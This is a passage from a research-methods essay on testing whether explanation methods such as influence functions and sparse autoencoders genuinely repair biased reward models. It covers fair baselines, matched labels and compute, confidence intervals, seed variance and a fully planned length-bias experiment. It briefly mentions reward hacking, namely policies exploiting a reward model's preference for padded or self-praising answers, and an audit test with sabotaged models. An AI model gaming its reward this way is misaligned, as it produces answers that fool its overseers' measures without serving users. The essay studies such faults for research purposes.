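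To separate these effects, researchers can put both reward models' scores on the same scale, train policies with several values of $\lambda$, and plot quality against distance for each reward model. If the repair helped, the repaired model's curve should be higher at the same distance. Razin and colleagues found that accurate reward models typically reached a given quality at a smaller distance, an advantage that a comparison after a fixed number of steps could miss. KL is an imperfect measure of distance because it adds up over tokens, so a policy can seem further away just because it writes longer answers.

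Finally, the tests have to cover more than the fault the developer set out to fix. The researchers saw the collapse in *R-Align* because they kept testing the policy on several kinds of task during training. When Liu, Xu and colleagues tried the unlearning repair without a penalty, it also did its damage outside the targeted prompts.

Tests of a repair aimed at padding should include questions about train times as well as proofs and essays, where a good answer has to be long. They should also check for answers that are too short, for example by counting how often the new policy leaves out a step or a warning that the reader needed.

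## What should the explanation method be compared with?

If a developer acts on an explanation and the next policy is better than the last, some of the improvement may come from the intervention itself. Measuring what the explanation added requires a comparison with a developer who intervened in the same way without it. Comparing with the unmodified reward model isn't enough, because an intervention usually involves several other changes.

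A repair based on an explanation may also add training data or training steps. Liu, Xu and colleagues, for instance, gave their repaired policy a further round of reinforcement learning that the original policy didn't get. Influence functions need a validation set of trusted labels, and a developer could have trained on those labels instead. In many repairs, a strong language model writes or filters the new pairs, so its judgement influences the reward model whether or not the explanation was right. Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

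### Six arms

| Arm | What follows if it does as well as the explanation |
|---|---|
| No change | The intervention achieved nothing |
| Random intervention of the same size | Changing the data or the model was enough, wherever the change fell |
| Same procedure, with explanations shuffled among examples | The procedure helped, but not the match between explanations and examples |
| Cheap score, such as the reward model's loss | A number the reward model already provides was enough |
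| Strong language model that reads the data | Reading the pairs was enough, without examining the reward model |
| Best method that explains nothing | The developer has no practical reason to use the explanation |

Even "no change" takes some care when the intervention edits a network. In SteerRM, Sun and colleagues found that the autoencoder's decoding alone shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14, depending on the layer. The proper baseline is therefore the reward model with its activations decoded and nothing removed. Another solution is to add the autoencoder's error back, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, do when they edit an ordinary language model. If $h$ is the activation, $z$ its features, $z'$ the edited features and $D$ the decoder, the next layer gets

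$$h' = D(z') + \big(h - D(z)\big)$$

which equals $h$ when the edit changes nothing.

A random baseline can be too easy to beat. If 10% of 15,000 labels are wrong, swapping 500 at random corrects about 50 and makes about 450 wrong, so almost any ranking will do better. Removing 500 random pairs does a reward model little harm, so random removal is harder to beat.

### Shuffling explanations

Hu and colleagues shuffled token rewards within a response, and their method's gain disappeared. This test can be adapted to data selection by shuffling influence scores only among similar pairs, such as those with about the same difference in length between the two responses. Shuffling scores among all 15,000 pairs would only produce another random selection. With the restricted shuffle, the shuffled scores flag as many padded answers as the real scores, but not the same ones. If selecting data with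 the shuffled scores works as well, the influence function did no more than find padded answers, which could have been done by counting tokens.

Min and colleagues didn't run this arm, but we can estimate part of the answer from their length experiment. They report average precision, which is the share of flagged pairs whose labels they had swapped, averaged over cut-offs that catch from a few to all of the swapped labels. Influence functions scored 0.237 and the reward model's confidence scored 0.094. All the swapped pairs have a longer chosen response, and they make up about 9 or 10% of such pairs, so picking at random among those would score about 0.09 or 0.10. The influence functions must therefore have used much more than which response was longer. Their advantage looks smaller in AUC because AUC covers the whole ranking, while average precision depends more on the top, where a developer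 would start.

A related control is to rank the training pairs differently and keep the rest of the procedure the same. In their experiment with a simulated expert and non-expert, Min and colleagues tried two other rankings, both based on how far a training pair's activations are from those of the expert's pairs, and adjusted the non-expert's weights as before. Both rankings made the non-expert's labels worse, whereas influence functions had made them much better, so the adjustment procedure alone can't explain the gain.

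When explanations are used to repair reward models, researchers can swap the explanations between models. With RewardExplainer, they could write RM-Mistral's training pairs from FsfairX's list of biases and FsfairX's pairs from RM-Mistral's list, keeping the helper model, checks and number of pairs the same. If each model improved as much with the other's list as with its own, the repair wouldn't depend on having examined that particular model. But the lists may overlap. If both begin with padding, an equal gain shows only that the two models share a fault, so researchers should swap only the biases that differ. The closest existing experiment is SteerRM's test of borrowed features, in which the exchange made results worse in most models.

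### A language model without the explanation

A language model that reads the preference pairs should be given the same trusted examples as the explanation method. Min and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro three worked examples each, then tried up to fifty and saw no improvement. Influence functions also needed about fifty validation pairs to detect length bias, so the comparison was fair in this respect. It was less fair in that the language models only picked the more helpful response and didn't rank the pairs, so a developer with time to check 500 of them would not have known where to start. Asking the models to rate how doubtful each label is would fix this.

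When a method already uses a helper model, the natural control removes only the explanation. For RewardExplainer, the control would show GPT-5.5 the same 50 pairs with the reward model's scores and ask it directly for a list of biases. If that list worked as well, the trained explainer would be unnecessary, although the scores it was trained on might still matter.

The best alternative that doesn't use explanations depends on the task. It may be a length penalty for a known length bias, or further training on good labels for bad labels. Finding it takes effort, and developers of an explanation method have little incentive to look hard.

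### When one method has extra labels

A hypothetical example shows how much trusted labels can matter. A dataset has 15,000 pairs of answers to questions about journey times, and in each pair the short answer is right and the long one is wrong. Labellers preferred the wrong answer in 7,650 pairs (51%). A reward model that distinguishes only these two kinds of answer will learn to give the right one a 49% chance of being preferred. Two methods are each allowed to swap 500 labels.

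One method ranks pairs by the reward model's loss. The reward model scores the long answer slightly higher, so its loss is highest on pairs where the labeller chose the short, correct answer. The method therefore swaps 500 correct labels, and the chance of a correct answer falls to 45.7%.

The other method uses an influence function and 500 more pairs from an expert who always picks the right answer. Every label that favours the wrong answer raises the loss on the expert's pairs. The method swaps 500 bad labels, and the chance of the right answer rises to 52.3%.

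The explanation had an advantage in this comparison because the loss-based method never had the expert's labels. If we add them to its training data, 7,850 of the 15,500 labels are right, and the reward model gives the right answer a 50.6% probability. The loss is then highest on the wrong labels. Using the same loss ranking to swap 500 of them raises the probability to 53.9%, which is higher than the influence function's result.

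| Labels swapped | Expert's pairs not in training | Expert's pairs in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 50.6% |
| 500 at random | 49.1% | 50.7% |
| 500 with the highest loss | 45.7% | 53.9% |
| 500 with the highest influence | 52.3% | 53.9% |

In the bottom right cell, the influence method also trains on the expert's pairs after using them to compute the influences. The two methods tie there, so with the same labels, the explanation adds nothing beyond what the loss provides.

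The tie isn't inevitable. If labellers had picked the wrong answer 60% of the time, 500 expert labels would be too few to change which answer the reward model favours. With the expert's pairs in training, ranking by loss would still swap good labels and end at 38.7%, while the influence function would end at 45.2%. Then again, a developer could count each expert label seven times, which would tip the reward model towards the right answer and make the loss useful again. A rival that may train on the labels should also be free to choose their weight. (With only one kind of question, the developer could train on the expert's labels alone. Real preference data is usually too varied for 500 labels to be enough.)

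In their main length experiment, Min and colleagues used 2,629 trusted pairs as the validation set, more than a sixth of the number of training pairs. The two comparison methods that measured distance between activations also used these pairs. They did poorly, with AUCs of 0.576 and 0.582, even though the researchers gave them an advantage by choosing the layer, out of 32, that best found the swapped labels for each method. But none of the comparison methods trained on the trusted pairs. The study should have included one that fine-tunes the reward model on them and then ranks the training data by the model's loss.

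Access to the test's examples matters in the same way. Sun and colleagues usually found SteerRM's formatting features with 500 synthetic pairs, but they also tried 500 pairs from RM-Bench, the benchmark on which they tested the repair. With the RM-Bench pairs, the Skywork model's gain on the Hard split rose from 9.2 points to 13.2. They reasonably present this as evidence that the method doesn't need synthetic data. It also suggests that using examples from the benchmark can add about four points, so a rival method would need the same examples for a fair comparison.

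### Computation, helper calls and tuning

Labels are the easiest resource to overlook, but the explanation method and the comparison method need to match on three others as well. The simplest way to match computation is to give both methods the same number of hours. For example, Min and colleagues' gradients for 100,000 pairs take about eleven hours to compute. In that time, a developer might instead train a second reward model and flag the pairs that the two models rank differently.

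Calls to a helper model are harder to match because many of them add nothing to the final data. For example, RewardExplainer's equal-data control didn't match the GPT-4o calls used to rewrite and check pairs, most of which never reached the training set. A control with the same number of calls could have GPT-4o check the labels of ordinary pairs and keep only the pairs whose labels it agrees with. This would show whether filtering by GPT-4o was enough without the explanations.

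Each method should get the same number of tuning trials, because trying more settings can make a method look better by chance. Suppose ten settings of a method are equally good, and chance makes the measured accuracy of each vary with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the ten will, on average, look about 0.8 points better than it is. An equally good method tried with only one setting would therefore look about 0.8 points worse on average. Researchers should pick each method's best setting on validation data and report its result on test data that played no part in the choice.

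### Adding sparse features to an existing toolkit

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied this rule to an interpretability method. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline ran on a front page, and trained small classifiers (probes) on a language model's activations. Five ordinary kinds of probe used the raw activations. The sparse probes used up to 128 features from a sparse autoencoder, selected as those whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They tried ten settings for each kind of probe.

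For each task, the researchers chose the probe with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on test data, once with sparse probes among the candidates and once without. This comparison, which they call the "quiver of arrows" test, measures what a new method adds to those a developer already has. Choosing the best of many sparse probes on the test data would have overstated their performance.

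With plenty of balanced data, a sparse probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding sparse probes as candidates slightly lowered average test performance. An extra candidate can lower test performance because it sometimes scores best on validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues expected sparse features to help more when data was scarce or one class was rare. In those settings, sparse probes were selected on up to 40 tasks, but average performance still didn't improve.

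Their experiment with wrong labels is the closest to cleaning preference data. They flipped up to half of the training labels at random and compared a sparse probe directly with logistic regression, because validation labels with the same errors couldn't be trusted to choose between them. The sparse probe again had no advantage. But labellers' errors are rarely random, and a feature that a person can recognise as "longer" might help more with a consistent bias than with random errors.

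Selecting features by their descriptions had mixed results. Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the eight features behind a probe and another, OpenAI's o1, rank them by relevance to the task. On test data that differed from the training data, using only the top-ranked feature instead of all eight raised the AUC by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, while a third task apparently needed all eight. A control would keep one feature chosen without its description, such as the one that differs most between classes.

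Sparse features also seemed promising for finding spurious correlations and poor-quality datasets, which is close to what SAFER does with preference pairs, but simple baselines then achieved similar results. In a post about the project, *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers write that they repeatedly believed promising results at first, and that the improvements disappeared once they tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted the autoencoders to outperform the baselines, which makes the negative result more credible.

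The negative result on harmful prompts from Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. But the two projects share some researchers, including Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, so they aren't fully independent.

### Prompting as a baseline

The best-known comparison of this kind is *AxBench*, by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Wu, Tan and colleagues behind the null-token gradient. *AxBench* tested whether methods can detect a concept in a text and steer a language model towards it. For each model layer tested, it took 500 concepts from published descriptions of sparse features and had GPT-4o-mini write examples of each. Supervised methods could train on 144 labelled examples per concept.

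For steering, a judge model gave each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any one makes the overall score zero. The researchers tried 14 steering strengths, chose the best one on half of the instructions and measured the result on the other half. The table averages results over two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models.

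| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning a few added weights (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with the labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |

As in the example of the expert's labels, the detection test compared methods that had different information. Wu, Arora and colleagues normally chose the autoencoder's feature by its published description, while the supervised methods learned from 144 labels. When they used the same labels to choose the feature, its AUC rose from 0.695 to 0.917, closing about 90% of the gap to the best method. Most of the autoencoder's apparent weakness in detection therefore came from a lack of labels.

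Counting words did almost as well as the autoencoder, whose AUC of 0.917 would look far more impressive without that comparison. Texts that GPT-4o-mini writes about a concept tend to use the same words, so a method can score above 0.9 on this test without much of a representation of the concept.

Using labels to choose the feature didn't improve steering at all. Adding the difference in average activations worked better than adding a feature's direction, and no activation-based method came close to prompting on average. Comparing against prompting, a strong baseline, changes the practical conclusion here, because a developer who wants a model to mention a bridge can prompt it to do so.

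### The replies

Wu, Arora and colleagues concede that poor feature descriptions explain part of the autoencoders' performance. The descriptions came from an automatic process that favours particular words over broader ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen tried to fix this by labelling features with users' tags from Stack Exchange posts. They matched each tag to the features that were active mainly in posts with that tag. After removing rare tags and features that had little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

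With these labels, steering in Gemma 2 9B scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA on several forums, but still below prompting. When responses were scored only on whether they included the concept, the gap between steering and prompting mostly closed.

This is a real improvement, but LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts and the autoencoder on new ones, such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, so they were probably easier. The selection had also removed features that seemed unlikely to steer well. Running LoRA on the same tags would show how much of the improvement comes from the method.

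Jørgensen and Hansen also object that AxBench used a single steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for each concept. Their reproduction suggests that the steering strength was not the main problem. They steered with 100 random features and the original descriptions, tuned the strength for each feature, and got results close to AxBench's. The features their procedure selected did better than random ones even with the original descriptions, so some of the gain came from choosing better features, not only from describing them better.

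Better labels can't help with features that an autoencoder never found. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on synthetic data whose true features they knew. In the conference version, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of those features while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data. Autoencoders may recover more features from real activations, but the result is a reason not to treat good reconstruction as evidence that the features are real.

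Another objection is that prompting is an unfair comparison, because developers trained these models to follow instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen make this point, though they also describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and less useful in production. The objection doesn't matter to someone who wants the behaviour, because the right comparison is the best available method, regardless of why it works well. It matters more for reward models that return only a number. Nobody has trained them to follow an instruction to ignore length, so the language model that reads the data replaces prompting as the comparison.

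These tests leave out one advantage of sparse autoencoders, which is that they find features without anyone specifying them first. Supervised methods, as Wu, Arora and colleagues note, require someone to specify the concept in advance. A developer who has never suspected padding can't collect labelled examples of it. To test this advantage, researchers would have to withhold information about the fault from every arm of the experiment, and give the language model the same unlabelled pairs and as much time to search them as the autoencoder gets.

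## How large a difference, over how many runs, counts as evidence?

Two arms with the same labels, computation and tuning can still score differently by chance. Suppose one policy gets 81 of 100 journey times right and another gets 78. The order might reverse on a different 100 questions, or after retraining both policies with a different random seed, the number that determines the order of the training data and the starting values of any new weights.

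### Luck in the test set

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from all the questions it might have contained. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ questions right, the standard error of that share, and of the difference between two models, are

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}, \qquad \text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

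SAFER uses sparse features to choose which preference pairs to drop. With 4% of the training pairs dropped, the 1B reward model scored 94.20% on RewardBench's safety section, compared with 92.97% after random removal. Shi and colleagues write that SAFER "significantly" outperforms the alternatives here, but they report no statistical test.

A lead of 1.23 points on the 740 safety pairs amounts to about nine pairs. The two scores have standard errors of 0.86 and 0.94 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of 1.27 points. The lead is smaller than its standard error, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.3 to 3.7 points.

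That calculation treats the two reward models as if they had faced different questions. In fact they faced the same 740 pairs after training on mostly the same data, so they probably fail on many of the same ones. Miller therefore recommends taking the difference on each question first. On a right-or-wrong test, this difference is zero wherever the models agree. If they disagree on a share $d$ of the pairs, and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy, the standard error becomes

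$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}}$$

With disagreement on 4% of the pairs (about 30), the standard error falls from 1.27 points to 0.73. The table shows how the strength of a nine-pair lead depends on the number of disagreements. The p-value, from an exact McNemar test, is the probability of a split at least this uneven if each disagreement were decided by a coin toss.

| Pairs on which the models disagree | Only SAFER right | Only random removal right | p-value |
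|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0 | 0.004 |
| 17 | 13 | 4 | 0.049 |
| 29 | 19 | 10 | 0.14 |
| 49 | 29 | 20 | 0.25 |

The lead is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the models disagree on 17 pairs or fewer. Shi and colleagues report overall accuracies, which aren't enough to work out the number of disagreements, but anyone with both models' scores could count them quickly.

Related questions provide less information than unrelated ones. Lambert and colleagues include the same 164 programming problems in six languages in RewardBench's reasoning section. A reward model that misses a bug in Python may well miss it in Java, so the 984 versions provide less evidence than 984 unrelated problems would. Miller accounts for this by treating each group of related questions as a unit when calculating the standard error. On a mathematics test that repeats 250 questions in ten languages,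 this made the standard error 1.88 times as large.

Policies add further noise because they sample their answers. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most noise on sets of 30 or 40 questions. Averaging scores over several answers to each question reduces this noise. In one of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable difference from 13.2 points to 7.5. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates noise in the answers from noise in the choice of questions, and argues that comparing results question by question can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

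### Luck in training

A confidence interval over test questions describes how the two trained models' scores might change on other questions, but not how they might change if the models were retrained. A larger test set therefore measures those two models more precisely, whereas a claim about an explanation method concerns all the models that developers might train with it.

With one training run per arm, the measured difference has a variance of about

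$$\text{Var}(\hat\delta) \approx \frac{d}{n} + 2s^2$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of true accuracy between runs of the same recipe. Suppose $d$ is 0.04 and $s$ is 0.8 points. The standard error is 1.35 points with 740 test pairs and 1.15 with 7,400. It can't fall below 1.13 however many pairs the researchers add.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared training recipes without checking how much results varied between runs of the same recipe. The researchers then trained one recipe three times, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the ±3.4 points they had expected from the choice of test questions.

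Several other studies measured the same kind of variation. *SD-Search* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to answer questions with a search engine, and *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) used it to train models to write code. *PRISM* (2026) trained a model to design teams of AI agents. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model.

| Study | Runs per recipe | Standard deviation between runs, in points |
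|---|---|---|
| *SD-Search* | 5 | About 0.8 on average score; 2.2–2.8 on a test with 125 questions |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 3 | 0.7–1.0 for 7B models; about 0.5 or less for 32B |
| *PRISM* | 3 | Mostly below 0.6; at most 1.9 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 3 | Mostly 1–3; at most 6.9 |

There is no standard value of $s$, so researchers have to measure it on their own task. The figure for the 125-question test is large partly because a deviation measured on a small test set includes some of that set's noise.

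Three runs give only a rough estimate of how much results vary between runs, and two give an even rougher one. If the results follow a bell curve, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one measured from three runs. *CaveBench* (2026) trained a model twice with each of two methods, SimPO and KTO, which learn directly from preference data without a separate reward model. The KTO runs scored 47.8% and 50.3%, and on one group of 200 questions they differed by 13 correct answers. Both SimPO runs scored 57.2%, which on its own might have suggested that seeds don't matter.

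Readers also have to check what variation a "±" measures. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) gives one model's accuracy on AIME24 as 54.17 ± 6.40 and states that this reflects four rounds of evaluation without repeated training.

Reward models trained on the same data also vary in the scores they give. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports results from ten reward heads trained on the same frozen language model and data. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from 3 to 14 (standard deviations of about 1.7 to 3.7). But a reward model's accuracy depends only on the gaps between its scores for different responses, so the variance of those gaps would be more informative.

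Seeds also complicate the paired test. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites earlier findings that models differing only in their seed reach nearly equal accuracy but disagree on individual predictions. Two reward models trained after random removal would therefore disagree on some safety pairs, and one might beat the other by nine pairs. A small p-value in the McNemar table would show that SAFER's reward model was better than the one it was compared with, but not that SAFER's choice of pairs was the reason.

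### How strong is SAFER's evidence?

Shi and colleagues don't say whether their accuracies come from single runs or averages. All ten figures for random removal match a whole number of correct pairs out of 740, as single runs would, but seven of SAFER's ten don't. For example, SAFER's 94.20% falls between the scores for 697 correct pairs (94.19%) and 698 (94.32%), so no single run could produce it. A plain average of two to five runs couldn't either. The SAFER figures may average the safety section's five subsets differently from RewardBench, which weights every safety pair equally. In that case, the two arms' scores aren't strictly comparable.

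Without repeated runs, the five removal ratios offer a rough estimate of the noise. The random arm's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.72 points across the ratios for the 1B model and 0.29 for the 3B model. Some of this may come from the ratio itself, but dropping 2% or 10% of the data at random probably makes little difference. The paper also gives two conflicting sets of figures for SAFER at 8% removal, which differ by 0.5 points for the 1B model and 1.2 for the 3B. If the discrepancy comes from separate runs rather than a typing error, it implies a standard deviation of 0.6 to 0.7 points. With that much noise, chance differences between training runs could easily produce most of the 1.23-point lead at 4%.

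SAFER's lead at all five ratios in both models is more convincing than that one comparison. If each ratio counts as a repetition, the average lead has a standard error of 0.31 points for the 1B model and 0.26 for the 3B, about a quarter and a fifth of the lead. Luck in training is therefore unlikely to explain the whole lead. But the repetitions aren't independent, because each model's five SAFER runs used the same ranking of the pairs. The pairs dropped at 10%, for example, include those dropped at 2%. All the runs also used the same 740 test pairs, on which SAFER may happen to do unusually well. SAFER probably helps on this benchmark, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

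### How many test pairs, and how many runs?

Researchers can work out the necessary size of an experiment in advance. A common standard is a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size $\delta$ when there is one. This requires $\delta$ to be $1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8$ standard errors, and $2.8^2 = 7.84$. For two fixed reward models and a paired test, Miller's sample-size formula then reduces to approximately

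$$n \approx \frac{7.84\, d}{\delta^2}$$

If the models disagree on 4% of pairs, detecting a one-point difference takes $7.84 \times 0.04 / 0.01^2$, or about 3,100 pairs. RewardBench's four main sections have 2,985 pairs in total. With only the 740 safety pairs, the test would reliably detect differences of 2.1 points or more, which is well above SAFER's average lead.

The corresponding formula for the number of training runs in each arm is

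$$R \approx \frac{2 \times 7.84\, s^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $s$ is now the deviation between runs on the test that the researchers will use. The table rounds the results to whole runs.

| Deviation between runs | To detect 0.5 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 16 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.8 points | 40 | 10 | 3 |
| 2.0 points | 251 | 63 | 16 |

The formula assumes that the researchers already know $s$, so the smallest entries are too optimistic. A single run per arm can't show how much runs vary.

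A few runs are enough to show a large effect. *PRISM* beat ordinary supervised fine-tuning by 3.18 points on average over its benchmarks, and that average varied by at most 0.20 points between runs of the same arm, so three runs per arm were plenty. The null-token method's 3.2-point gain over step scores alone is harder to judge, because Wu, Tan and colleagues didn't estimate the variation between runs. If their 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, as the coding models of that size did, the gain from one run per arm would be 2.3 standard errors, but only 1.1 if the standard deviation were 2 points.

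Ten runs per arm are practical for small reward models. Shi and colleagues report 420 hours of reward-model training on RTX 4090D graphics cards. Their main experiments on dropping pairs and swapping labels trained 56 reward models, or about 7.5 hours per model. At that rate, ten runs with SAFER's selection and ten with random removal would take about 150 hours, or six days on a single card.

Training a policy can take far more compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted its training curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of its larger runs. It ran its main recipe three times and used the variation between runs as an error margin for judging other recipes. This avoids repeating every recipe, provided the others are about as stable as the main one.

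Researchers also have to decide which steps to repeat. Each run with random removal should drop a new random set of pairs, or one lucky draw will affect all ten. SAFER selects pairs using a first reward model and an autoencoder, each with its own random seed. Repeating only the final training would therefore test one particular ranking, so researchers who want to test the method would also have to retrain both models and rank the pairs again.

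### Picking the best of several settings

The more settings a method is tuned over, the more its best score benefits from chance. If the scores of equally good settings vary independently with standard deviation $s$, the best of two will look about $0.56s$ too good on average, the best of five $1.16s$ and the best of twelve $1.63s$. With the 1B random arm's standard deviation of 0.72 points, the best of five removal ratios would look about 0.8 points better than it is.

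SAFER's best safety accuracy came at 4% removal in both models. For the 1B model, random removal also did best at 4%, so comparing each method's best result leaves SAFER's 1.23-point lead unchanged. For the 3B model, the same comparison reduces the lead from 2.1 points to 1.7.

The number of features is different, because random removal has no such setting to tune. At 4% removal, the 1B model scored 92.97% with 16 features, the same as with random removal. It scored 94.20% with the published 32 features and 93.38% with 64. A real optimum near 32 could produce this pattern, but so could noise of the size estimated above. Shi and colleagues don't seem to have simply published their highest score, since a smaller autoencoder reached 94.46% at 8% removal.

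Choosing the setting on separate validation data removes luck in the test set but not luck in training. Suppose five removal ratios are equally good, and a developer trains one reward model with each. With a large validation set, the developer will correctly identify the best of the five models, and it will also do well on the test set. But that model is best only because of its seed, so the next model trained at the same ratio will probably be worse.

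The test score is fair for a developer who plans to use that model. To evaluate the method, researchers should choose the ratio on validation data, train new models at that ratio with new seeds, and test only those. They should do the same for the control.

The choice of when to stop training can also affect the measured difference. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, models trained by one AI agent averaged 58.7% in mathematics at their final checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between seeds. At the checkpoints that scored best on a separate proxy test, they averaged 61.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points. For another agent's models, both ways of choosing a checkpoint gave identical results. An experiment that used the final checkpoint for one arm and the best checkpoint for the other could therefore find a difference of more than two points between identical methods.

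## What would a full demonstration look like?

A full demonstration would start with a reward model that favours longer answers, act on an explanation of that bias, and end by counting how many journey times a newly trained policy gets right. The version described here uses influence functions to choose which preference pairs to drop. Most of the steps would be the same for other explanation methods.

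### The experiment, step by step

Before training anything, the researchers publish the claim they intend to test and fix the training settings, the number of runs and the test questions. For example, they might claim that dropping the 1,000 pairs with the highest influence produces a policy whose accuracy on journey times is at least 2 percentage points higher than if they drop the 1,000 pairs that a language model rates most doubtful. The claim has to be about a single comparison, because eight arms make 28 possible comparisons and one of them could easily look impressive by chance.

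Next, an expert labels 200 trusted pairs. The short answer should be right in half of them and the long answer in the other half, so that the set can expose wrong choices of short answers as well as long ones. In the earlier two-parameter example, the only validation pair had a short right answer, so the one training pair in which the labeller had wrongly chosen a short answer got an influence of zero. With one validation pair of each kind, all seven wrong labels get an influence of 1.0 and all thirteen right ones get a negative influence.

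The researchers then train a first reward model on 15,000 preference pairs and compute each pair's influence on the loss over the trusted pairs. The explanation is that the highest-ranked pairs taught the reward model to favour length. If so, lengthening an answer should raise its score by less after the reward model is retrained without those pairs. The researchers can test this by rewriting answers to be longer or shorter, measuring length in characters as *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* does.

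A written rule requires dropping the 1,000 top-ranked pairs, without exceptions. If someone reads the flagged pairs first and keeps the ones that look right, the result will partly reflect that person's judgement. All arms add the trusted pairs to the training data, and they differ only in which pairs they drop.

| Arm | Pairs dropped |
|---|---|
| No change | None |
| Random | 1,000 at random, drawn afresh for each run |
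| Shuffled | The top 1,000 after shuffling influence scores among pairs with similar length differences |
| Loss | The 1,000 with the highest loss under a reward model that also trained on the trusted pairs |
| Language-model reader | The 1,000 labels that a language model, given the trusted pairs as examples, rates most doubtful |
| Length count | The 1,000 in which the chosen answer is longer by the most characters |
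| Influence functions | The 1,000 with the highest influence |
| Oracle (planted faults only) | The 1,000 whose labels the researchers swapped |

In each arm, the researchers train ten reward models with different seeds. Ten runs are enough to reliably detect a 2-point difference if the standard deviation between runs is at most 1.6 points. The researchers test each reward model on held-out pairs, including many in which the longer answer is right, and measure the effect of length again.

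The researchers then use each reward model to train one policy, always from the same starting policy. They save copies of each policy during training so that they can compare the arms at the same KL distance from the start. A program checks the journey times. Two judge models from different families compare the policies' answers to other prompts, such as requests for essays or advice, and people rate a sample. The arms should have code names until the analysis is finished, so that the analysts can't favor the one they hope will do best.

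### With a planted fault

In one version of the experiment, the researchers create the bias themselves. They take 1,000 pairs in which the labeller chose the shorter answer and swap the labels. They then know which pairs a perfect method would drop, and the oracle arm drops exactly those. This makes it possible to score a method by the share of the possible gain that it recovers:

$$\text{recovered gain} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{random}}{\text{oracle} - \text{random}}$$

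Suppose the policies get 70% of journey times right after random removal, 74% with the language-model reader, 75% with influence functions and 78% with the oracle. The reader recovers $(74-70)/(78-70) = 0.50$ of the possible gain and influence functions recover $(75-70)/(78-70) = 0.63$. Influence functions beat random removal by five points, but a developer could gain four of those by asking a language model to read the pairs. The one-point lead over the reader is smaller than the two points in the published claim, so the claim would fail.

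A score of 0 means the method did no better than random removal, and a harmful method scores below 0. A score above 1 is possible because the original data will contain mistakes that nobody planted, and a good method may find some of them. The oracle should take the same action as the method. If it corrected the swapped labels instead of dropping the pairs, a method that dropped exactly the right pairs would probably still score below 1.

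The recovered-gain ratio becomes unreliable when the oracle barely beats random removal. Half a point of random variation in the method's score changes the ratio by 0.06 when the gap between oracle and random is eight points, but by 0.5 when the gap is one point. Researchers should therefore run the random and oracle arms first, plant a stronger fault if the two hardly differ, and report the accuracies alongside the ratio.

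### With a natural fault

The other version starts from ordinary preference data and a bias that nobody planted. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that natural biases are difficult to study because several are entangled with one another and nobody can observe the true reward. Its experiments avoid both problems by adding a bonus to the reward for one known trait at a time, such as self-praise.

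To choose a natural fault, researchers can use He and colleagues' rule for finding biases. Length, for example, would qualify if padding a response raised its score and trimming it lowered the score in pairs where the reward model disagrees with people. They should apply this rule before they see how any repair performs, so that they can't pick a fault that suits their method.

Nobody knows which of the 15,000 labels are wrong, so there is no oracle here. Reading every pair for two minutes would take 500 hours, and careful readers would still disagree about some of them. The researchers therefore have to compare the arms' scores directly with each other. They can also have people who don't know which arm dropped which pairs read 100 of the dropped pairs from each arm and count the wrong labels.

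This version matters more in practice because developers need to remove natural biases. But if a method fails here, the planted version can help explain why. If the method recovers most of a planted gain, it can at least find one kind of bad label, but if it recovers nothing, it probably has a more basic problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) uses a similar pairing for image classifiers, comparing ways of correcting them, some guided by explanations, on both synthetic and real datasets.

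Either version would benefit from adding a reward model without the length bias, to check whether the method falsely reports one. Anthropic included this kind of check in a test of its audits, where an auditor had to identify three sabotaged models in a group that also contained two harmless ones.

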